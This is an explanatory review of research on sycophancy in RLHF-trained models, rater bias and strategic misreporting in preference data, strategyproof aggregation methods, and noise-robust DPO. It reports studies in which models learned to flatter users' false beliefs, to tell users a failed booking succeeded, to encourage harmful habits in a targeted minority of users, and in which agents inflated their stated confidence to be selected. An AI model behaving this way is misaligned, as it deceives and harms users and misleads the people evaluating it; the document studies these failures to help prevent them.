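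In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That will help if users come to regret the flattery, but they may not. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased, and were more willing to use them again.

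### How training amplifies a slight preference

Researchers had documented sycophancy well before this update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that alone didn't show that the feedback caused their sycophancy.

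Shapira and colleagues worked out when it would be. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. From the formula for the optimal policy, they derive

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

where r is the reward, β is the strength of optimisation, and Z is the average of exp(β × r). Both the average and the covariance are taken over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × r) than correcting ones. Training then increases agreement, and otherwise it doesn't. When β is small, the change is approximately

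β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the base model's rate of agreement.

Suppose the base model agrees half the time, agreeing answers get a reward of 1.2, and corrections get 1.0. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(5 × 0.2) = 2.72, so agreement rises from 50% to 73%. The approximation gives 75%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. This slight preference would be easy to overlook in the data, but training on it produces a model that agrees with the false belief almost three-quarters of the time. The result depends heavily on how often the base model already agreed. If the base model were confident of the facts whatever the user believed, and so agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to just 2.7%.

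Under strong optimisation, the kind of answer with the higher average reward can become less common. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Agreement averages 1 and correction only 0.2, and with β = 1 agreement rises from 50% to 62% of answers. With β = 5 it falls to 6%, because optimisation now strongly favours the few corrections that score 2. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could have the opposite effect, so an auditor should look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

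Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one directly show which kind raters prefer. For each such mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, B equals the difference in average reward. In the example, B = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2.

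B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. They then choose agreeing answers 54% of the time overall, but B is about −0.09, because their strong preference against the agreeing answer in the tenth pair outweighs their slight preference for it in the other nine. An auditor who counts only wins could get the sign of B wrong. B can also mislead if the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, unless B is large compared with the model's errors.

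To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a mistaken suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

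To test whether this tilt predicts behaviour, they also generated several answers from another model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement increased on the prompts tilted towards it and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure also means that the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the tilt towards agreement may come from style, since the instruction to support the user could produce warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for this. The three reward models were also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

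### A penalty that cancels the growth

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the example, m₁ / m₀ = exp(6) / exp(5), so λ = 0.2. The penalty lowers the reward for agreeing from 1.2 to 1.0, and agreement returns to 50%. The researchers prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base model, this one stays closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

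They have not tested this penalty in training, but Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy when a system picks the best of several answers. A developer would probably use one penalty for all false-belief prompts, because setting a separate value for each would take a lot of resources and the values might not carry over to new prompts.

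The developer would also need a program that recognises agreement, including when the model agrees by leaving out an objection, and the model would tend to learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The program would have to detect when the user is wrong, too, because penalising agreement with true beliefs would remove the model's reward for rightly agreeing.

Even a perfect penalty only restores the base model's rate, which in the example means endorsing a falsehood half the time. This limit matters because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

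### What three preference datasets reward

Researchers at Meta found a weaker preference for agreement when they examined human choices directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree when the user is right. They had an AI grader judge whether each user claim was valid and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

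They applied this to three datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public set of comparisons by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena records the votes of visitors to the ranking site, and Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The gaps were +10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, +8.6 for Chatbot Arena and +1.5 for Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

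The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the overall gaps shrank to +2.3, +2.0 and +0.1. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was also 4.1 points less likely than its rival to push back without good reason. Some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

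Chatbot Arena also contained an exception. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided judgment of someone else's conduct, the gap towards agreement was +23.4 points, compared with +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. Earlier work had also found modest effects. Sharma and colleagues described 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs by 23 features of the answers, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.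 In a follow-up that the Meta researchers cite, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found slightly more social sycophancy, meaning excessive validation of a person's self-image, in preferred answers across four datasets.

### Reconciling the two results

The Meta figures look small partly because they are averages over all pairs, including the many in which both answers agree inappropriately or neither does. Those pairs can't show which behaviour raters prefer. In 8.8% of HH-RLHF pairs, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately, and in 6.4% only the rejected answer did. So when exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 8.8 / (8.8 + 6.4) = 58% of the time.

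The table gives the same calculation for all three datasets. The last column shows what would happen if a reward model learned exactly that preference and training started from 50% agreement with β = 5.

| Dataset | Gap, all agreement (points) | Gap, inappropriate agreement (points) | Wins for the one answer that agrees inappropriately | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +2.3 | 58% | 83% |
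| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | 55% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | 50% | 52% |

The Chatbot Arena row nearly matches the worked example above, so a 2-point gap in the data can occur with a large change in behaviour. The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

This calculation is rough because it pools very different prompts. It could overstate the effect of agreement if the winning answers were also better in other ways, especially in Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models. Errors by the AI grader could instead pull the measured preference towards zero, if they are unrelated to which answer won. The main grader marked 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement, while another marked 31% of the same answers.

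The reward model may also generalise from one kind of prompt to another. If raters reward agreement mainly when users are right, a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may learn that agreement is good in general. It would then score agreement higher on the false-belief prompts that Shapira and colleagues used, even if the raters never rewarded a false answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the three datasets. Training a reward model on each dataset and scoring the same set of false-belief prompts would help settle the question, provided the agreeing and correcting answers matched in length and tone.

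Results from real training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. Some kinds of sycophancy decreased when they picked the best of up to 32 answers, and others increased during reinforcement learning. With the same reward model, they got less sycophantic answers by adding an explicit request for truthfulness to the conversation it scored. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but by default it gave truth too little weight.

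### People who rate answers to their own prompts

The difference between the datasets may depend partly on who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answers. People tend to favour answers that match their beliefs, and someone who states a misconception in a prompt usually believes it, while a different rater may not.

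Suppose a prompt's author holds a misconception, and raters choose the answer that fits their own belief 80% of the time. If the author rates the answers, the one that agrees with the misconception wins 80% of the time. If strangers rate them and 30% share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the time, and the reward model learns to favour correction. But if 60% share it, the agreeing answer still wins 56% of the time. Having strangers rate the answers would therefore help less the more common the misconception is.

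The Meta results partly fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's visitors rate answers to their own prompts, and they strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in subjects, instructions and raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raters writing their own prompts. HH-RLHF is also hard to classify. Its crowdworkers talked to the model themselves, but the Meta researchers describe them as playing the part of a user, so they may not have believed the premises of the questions they were paid to invent.

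A direct test would take prompts written by people who hold a false belief and have both the writers and randomly chosen strangers rate the same answers. Using strangers as raters would probably not remove the bias completely. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two responses to someone else's misconception, a convincing one that supported it and a helpful one that corrected it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They may simply have missed the error, since they had no internet access.

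Rando and Tramèr suggested separating prompt writing from rating as a defence against backdoors. A developer who did this might also reduce how often honest raters reward agreement. But raters who didn't write the question don't know why it was asked, and knowing this is the main advantage of feedback from users.

### Rubrics and user profiles

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement, because the judge's instructions can contain it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

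They chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and wrote two rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rubrics emphasising the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, against 36.93% for those trained with the opposite rubrics.

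A neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points. But all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the average difference had grown from 1.66 points at step 500 and was still growing. When the researchers picked values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often real rubrics do. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

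User profiles had a larger effect in the Meta study, without any further training. Many assistants receive a summary of the user before each question. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to endorse a fictional person's doubtful claim. Placing a paragraph about that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. When such a conversation came between the correct profile and the message, the increase was only 2.42 points.

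The fictional people expressed their views more clearly than most real users do, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But Jain and colleagues (2026) studied real people's interactions and found that memory profiles often increased agreement. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The figures for profiles and rubrics measure changes in a model's behaviour, while the gaps in the three datasets measure raters' choices, so their sizes are not directly comparable. A clean preference dataset doesn't guarantee a candid assistant, so auditors also have to test the finished model with the profiles and memory it will use.

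### When only a few users reward harmful answers

Personal information can also let a model learn during training to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

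In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to vote against answers that mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to provide it. Users in both settings could vote honestly and still reward these answers. For example, a user who believes the trip is booked has good reason to be pleased.

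Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed the 2% as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions omitted those traits.

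Behaviour confined to 2% of users can change an average over all users by at most 2 points, so an auditor could easily mistake the change for noise. The model scored the same as the original model on the sycophancy tests published by Sharma and colleagues. All the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how common such people are or how clearly they would reveal themselves.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the models' scores on standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one.

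Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the prompts used in training, because a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. For user votes, that means reading the conversations that received a thumbs-up, separately for different kinds of users.

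## Combining feedback from raters who want to steer the result

How much strategic raters can gain by misreporting depends on how the developer combines their reports.

Suppose three raters score an answer from 1 to 10, and they want the final score to be 3, 4 and 7 respectively. If all three report honestly, the average is 4.7. By reporting 10, the third rater can raise the average to 5.7, which is closer to 7. If the other two then report 1, the average falls to 4, and no rater can move it closer to the score they want by changing their own report. A final score of 4 is reasonable, but the reports now falsely suggest that two raters detest the answer and one thinks it is perfect.

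The median, or middle report, stays at 4 whether the third rater reports 7 or 10. The third rater can change it only by reporting less than 4, and the first only by reporting more than 4, so either would move the result further from the one they want. The second rater already has the desired result. A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, and the median is strategyproof on a single scale when everyone prefers results nearer their own ideal. However, the median does not account for strength of feeling, so a third rater who sincerely wanted a 10 would also get a 4.

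### How reward learning counts votes

In most preference training, a rater picks one of two answers and doesn't give a numerical score that they could exaggerate. If there were only two answers and the majority decided between them, raters would have no reason to vote dishonestly, because voting for the answer they like less could only help that answer. But a reward model combines comparisons among many answers, which gives raters more opportunity to steer the result by misreporting their preferences.

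*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters differ in ways the data does not record, such as income or values. It proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

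In their example, a chatbot that helps students with college admissions can mention or omit the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 from being told about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2. But the low-income students have no honest way to show how much they care, so mentioning it loses 80% of comparisons and the reward model gives it the lower score.

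Raters can steer the result by ranking answers dishonestly, a problem voting theorists have long known about in the Borda count. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C. The table shows each answer's average share of wins against the other two.

| How the raters vote | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honestly | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B's two supporters rank A last | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
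| A's three supporters also rank B last | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the second row, three of the five raters still choose A over B, but B scores about 0.3 higher. If both answers start equally likely and the optimisation strength β is 5, the trained model produces B nearly five times as often as A. With honest votes, it would produce A seven to eight times as often as B. Retaliation puts A back in first place, but C, which everyone likes least, then scores above B.

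Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. An auditor can tell from a wide range that raters are applying different standards, but not whether they are sincere.

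### One rater against the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal definition of strategyproofness for RLHF. Each of k raters judges a fixed set of pairs and has a private reward function, which says how much that rater values each answer. The rater can vote according to this function or according to an invented one. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the others report,

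expected true reward after honest votes ≥ expected true reward after false votes

where the reward is what the finished policy is worth to that rater. A weaker version allows a gain of up to ε from lying. The definition covers only lies that follow some invented reward function consistently. A rater who judges most pairs honestly and reverses ten chosen votes may fall outside it.

Two recent methods for raters with conflicting values are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's rewards separately and looks for the policy with the highest total. Suppose one rater values only humour and another only detail. Answer a has 0.5 of each, and answer b has 0.75 of humour and no detail. If both raters report honestly, a wins with a total of 1 against 0.75 for b. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the reported total for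 a falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75. Answer b then wins, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, using the following construction. Suppose ten raters each get a reward of about 1 from answer a and nothing from answer b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Answer b also ends with a proverb, which none of the raters values. The eleventh rater votes as if proverbs were worth 10, which is just enough to outweigh the ten honest raters. The developer then trains the model to give answer b, and the raters' true total reward falls from about 10 to 0.01.

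Raters can also exaggerate this way when they vote between two answers, because the Bradley-Terry model treats a more consistent preference as a stronger one. A rater who chooses the answer with a proverb 73% of the time appears to value proverbs at 1, while one who chooses it practically every time appears to value them at 10 or more.

The proof applies to a method that adds up separately estimated rewards, and it depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. If the ten honest raters also valued their answer at 10, they would outweigh the lie by ten to one. Ordinary RLHF trains one reward model on everyone's votes and counts each vote once, however strongly the rater seems to feel. The Borda example shows that raters can manipulate this method too, but the proof doesn't show that one contractor among InstructGPT's 40 could have ruined the model.

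### The cost of ruling out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a fully strategyproof method can perform very badly. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. By this theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three different candidates is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

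The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies if each possible answer is treated as a candidate and raters can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one rater's ranking or only ever choose between two answers.

Suppose there are 40 raters and the method always picks one particular rater's favorite answer. That rater values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other 39 value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method picks X, which has a total value to the raters of about 1, although Y has a total value of almost 40. A method that can only choose between two answers can do even worse, because every rater may dislike both.

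Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. Suppose each of the 40 raters values a different favourite at 1, the same compromise at 0.99, and everything else at about 0. The lottery picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1 in total, while the compromise is worth 39.6. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed candidates. With k raters, a strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, though even a dictatorship can do well when raters largely agree.

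### A median for each quality

The bound depends on letting raters have any preferences at all over the answers. With some restrictions, Kleine Buening and colleagues get close to both honesty and good results, using an algorithm they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's votes how much that rater values each of d qualities, such as humour or detail.
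2. Surround each estimate with the range of values that the votes leave plausible.
3. For each quality, take the median across raters, and repeat this for every plausible combination of values.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The algorithm relies on three assumptions. A rater's reward must be a weighted sum of qualities that the developer has listed in advance. It must be possible to raise or lower any one quality in the model without changing the others. And each rater must judge pairs that vary enough to reveal the weight they give each quality.

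The theorem does not apply under the assumption that the model can vary each quality separately. If the raters' weights were known exactly, the best policy would maximise every quality with a positive median weight and minimise the rest. Training then amounts to a majority vote between two options for each quality, so honest voting is safe. The assumption fails in the example of humour and detail, where the funnier answer had less detail. It also fails for brevity and completeness, and for correcting a user and agreeing with them.

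Real votes give only estimates, so a small incentive to lie remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

gain from lying ≤ κ × √(d/n)

shortfall from the best policy ≤ √(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

where n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ and κ* are large when those comparisons reveal little, κ about any policy the training could produce and κ* about the best one. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first part of the shortfall but doubles the second, unless each rater also judges four times as many pairs. These results are theoretical, and a language model's answers differ in far more ways than a developer could list.

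### Charging raters for their influence

A developer can instead make misreporting expensive. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists, charge each participant for the loss they impose on everyone else:

payment = best total the others could have had without you − total the others actually get

Suppose two raters prefer answer A to B by amounts worth $2 and $3 to them, and a third prefers B by $4. A wins by $5 to $4. Without the first rater, B would have won by $4 to $3, so that rater pays $1, the net loss to the other two. The second rater pays $2 for the same reason. If the third rater claims $6, B wins, but they must pay $5 for a result worth $4 to them.

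In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted these payments to groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a complete reward model. They proved that a group can nearly always gain by misreporting if there are no payments, for instance by understating how much it values the answers it likes least. The payments make honest reporting each group's best strategy, whatever the other groups report.

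The experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. Without payments, a group gained by exaggerating its size or its disagreement with the other group. With payments, honesty brought the highest net benefit in every case. To save computation, the experiments used a set of existing blended models instead of training a new one for each report. Calculating exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how the others would have fared without it. Using saved versions of the model from the main run avoids these extra runs but weakens the guarantee.

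*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar charges for individual raters who report probabilities instead of choosing one answer. In its example of misreporting, all raters but one believe answer A has a 20% chance of being better, and the last believes it has a 60% chance. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Honest reports yield 33% for A. If the last rater reports 87% instead, the result is about 60%, which matches that rater's belief no matter how many others disagree.

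Companies normally pay raters, so charging them would be strange. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose taxes or the company could make personalised deductions. Few users would pay to click a thumbs-up. VCG payments also make people state their interests truthfully, but they don't exclude interests that shouldn't count. If a recommendation is worth more to a painkiller manufacturer than its absence is worth to everyone else, the manufacturer can buy it.

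### Weighting raters by their record

Another approach gives more influence to raters whose past reports turned out to be right. In the scheme proposed by Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters state the probability that one answer is better. The system later learns which answer customers preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

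where α sets how quickly errors reduce the weight. A rater who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 after reporting 70%, and 0.30 after reporting 100%. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight.

Slightly different rules can reward lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a rule that gives a report full weight if it is within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight if it is within 0.5, and none otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%. The paper also proves that estimating accuracy from agreement, as Dawid-Skene does, can reward lying, because raters can gain weight by reporting what they expect the majority to report.

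Hao and Duan's scheme needs a reliable outcome to compare with each report. The 2024 version uses customers' later experience. The 2026 version is limited to matters such as road traffic and radio signals, where sensors eventually reveal the answer. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks such checks. Most questions of tone or politics also lack them, and these are the questions for which developers most need preference data. If the check is wrong with probability ε, a rater's best strategy is to misreport by some amount no greater than ε.

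They proved that the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater, exceeding it by at most 3 × √(ln N / 2T) for N raters and T rounds. With 40 raters and weekly rounds, this limit is still above 0.5 after a year. It takes about five years to fall below 0.25, the squared error from always reporting 50%. Learning can be much faster in practice. In a simulation with five raters, the best had over 90% of the weight within 500 rounds, though the next best was hardly better than a coin toss. Concentrating the weight on one rater is useful for questions of fact but defeats the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public.

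Both papers assume that raters want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about the finished policy. Such a rater could build up weight first and then lie selectively. With 50 questions per round and α = 0.25, one complete lie reduces the rater's weight by less than 1%.

Whether the median is strategyproof can depend on what raters want. In the opening example it was strategyproof because the raters cared about the final score. Hao and Duan proved in 2024 that it is not when raters want the system to select their own report, because they will try to guess the middle one.

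### When raters work together

The guarantees for the median algorithm and for VCG payments cover one rater or group that deviates alone. On a single scale, the median is also safe against raters who collude, as Hao and Duan note, but with several qualities raters can trade votes. Suppose one rater badly wants more humour and slightly less detail, a second badly wants more detail and slightly less humour, and a third wants less of both. Honest voting reduces both qualities by two votes to one. If the first two agree to vote for more of each, both get what they care about most. Each would do even better by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so they need to trust each other.

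VCG payments are easier to defeat. In the earlier example, answer B was $1 behind. If a fourth rater who slightly prefers B joins, and the third and fourth raters each claim that B is worth $100 to them, B wins. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim would have been enough for B to win. One person with two accounts could do the same.

| Method | What the developer must know | What raters are assumed to want | Effect of collusion |
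|---|---|---|---|
| Median for each quality | Which votes came from which rater, and which qualities matter | A policy closer to their own values | Raters can trade votes, and any majority decides |
| VCG payments | What each result is worth to each rater in money, as reported | The best result after paying | Two participants can win without paying |
| Weighting by past accuracy | Which answer proved right | As much weight as possible | Raters can't raise one another's weight unless they can falsify the outcome, but can use their weight together |

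### AI agents that overstate their confidence

AI systems that report to one another can have the same incentive. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents each proposed material for a search query and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator used the two proposals with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each proposal and the agent's initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoff rules.

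When the payoff depended on selection, agents raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the selection cutoff. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed it.

A reward for accuracy isn't enough to prevent lying near the cutoff, because an agent that overstates its confidence by d loses only an amount proportional to d² but gains the whole benefit of selection if it crosses the cutoff. If selection is worth 0.04 and the loss is exactly d², an agent gains from any overstatement of less than 0.2 that gets it selected.

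Zhou and colleagues tried subtracting the benefit of selection from the agent's payoff, with and without a VCG-style charge. The agents had a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, but they chose which one to submit. With accuracy rewards alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Subtracting the benefit reduced this to 2.1%, and adding the charge reduced it to 0.8%. The method requires the developer to know the benefit almost exactly. The researchers leave collusion to future work.

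The agents were told the payoff rules, so the experiment shows that they respond to stated incentives, not that they seek influence unprompted. Still, a developer who gives more weight to an AI grader's confident verdicts should check that training doesn't also reward the grader for having its verdicts used.

### How much one rater can change

None of these studies measured how far a single rater has moved a deployed model, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose 55% of a panel's votes favour answer A. One rater mildly prefers B and would choose it 73% of the time when voting honestly, but decides to choose it every time. The table shows how often the trained model then produces A, if both answers start out equally likely and β = 5.

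| Panel, with equal shares of the work | Votes for A | Trained model produces A |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 55.0% | 73% |
| One of 40 raters exaggerates | 54.3% | 70% |
| Four of 40 exaggerate | 52.3% | 61% |
| One of 10,000 exaggerates | 55.0% | 73% |
| One of five specialists exaggerates | 49.6% | 48% |

One rater in a pool of 10,000 changes the model's behaviour by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so lying is hardly worth the effort. Raters also seldom know how others voted or what the finished model does. But even on a large project, only five people may judge questions about one country's tax law, and one of them can reverse the result on that subject. Each participant also has real influence in a small representative panel or a group of companies that share a model.

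Strategyproof methods are most useful when there are few participants, each with a large share of the votes. In a large anonymous pool, a rater acting alone has little influence. The greater danger there is a coordinated group, and most strategyproofness guarantees don't hold against one.

An auditor can measure influence by retraining the reward model without each rater in turn, and without each group of raters who vote alike, and checking which answers change rank. Measuring how much a rater could gain by lying is harder, because the auditor has to search for the best possible lie. An and Du warn that in auctions designed by machine learning, a weak search underestimates this gain, so the auction looks more resistant to lying than it is.

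## Training on preference data that may be partly false

Payments and voting rules can reduce the number of false votes, but a developer can't count on preventing them all. The training method then has to produce a good model from records that include some false ones nobody has identified. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what the developer has to know in advance.

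### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose each recorded choice is reversed at random with probability e. If a share p of votes favour an answer before any reversals, the expected share in the data is e + (1 − 2e) × p. With p = 90% and e = 20%, that is 74%. A developer who knows e can recover p by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e, which here gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into training. Ordinary DPO gives each record a loss, which is small when the model favours the recorded winner. Robust DPO also calculates the loss for the reversed order and combines the two:

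robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded order − e × loss on the reversed order] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 20%, this is 1.33 times the recorded loss minus 0.33 times the reversed one. If a share q of the records favour answer a, the loss for preferring a gets a total weight of (q − e) / (1 − 2e) across all records. This is the correction above, so training proceeds as if 90% of the votes favoured a. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds a share of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. It would turn 74% into 64%, which makes the model more cautious but moves it further from the true 90%.

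Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews, with 40% of the preferences flipped at random. It reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. On Anthropic's dialogue data, without added flips, assuming a flip rate of 10% worked best. With that setting, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2 7B by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

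The correction for flipped labels needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, where e is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The correction also increases the influence of every record on the model, including the false ones.

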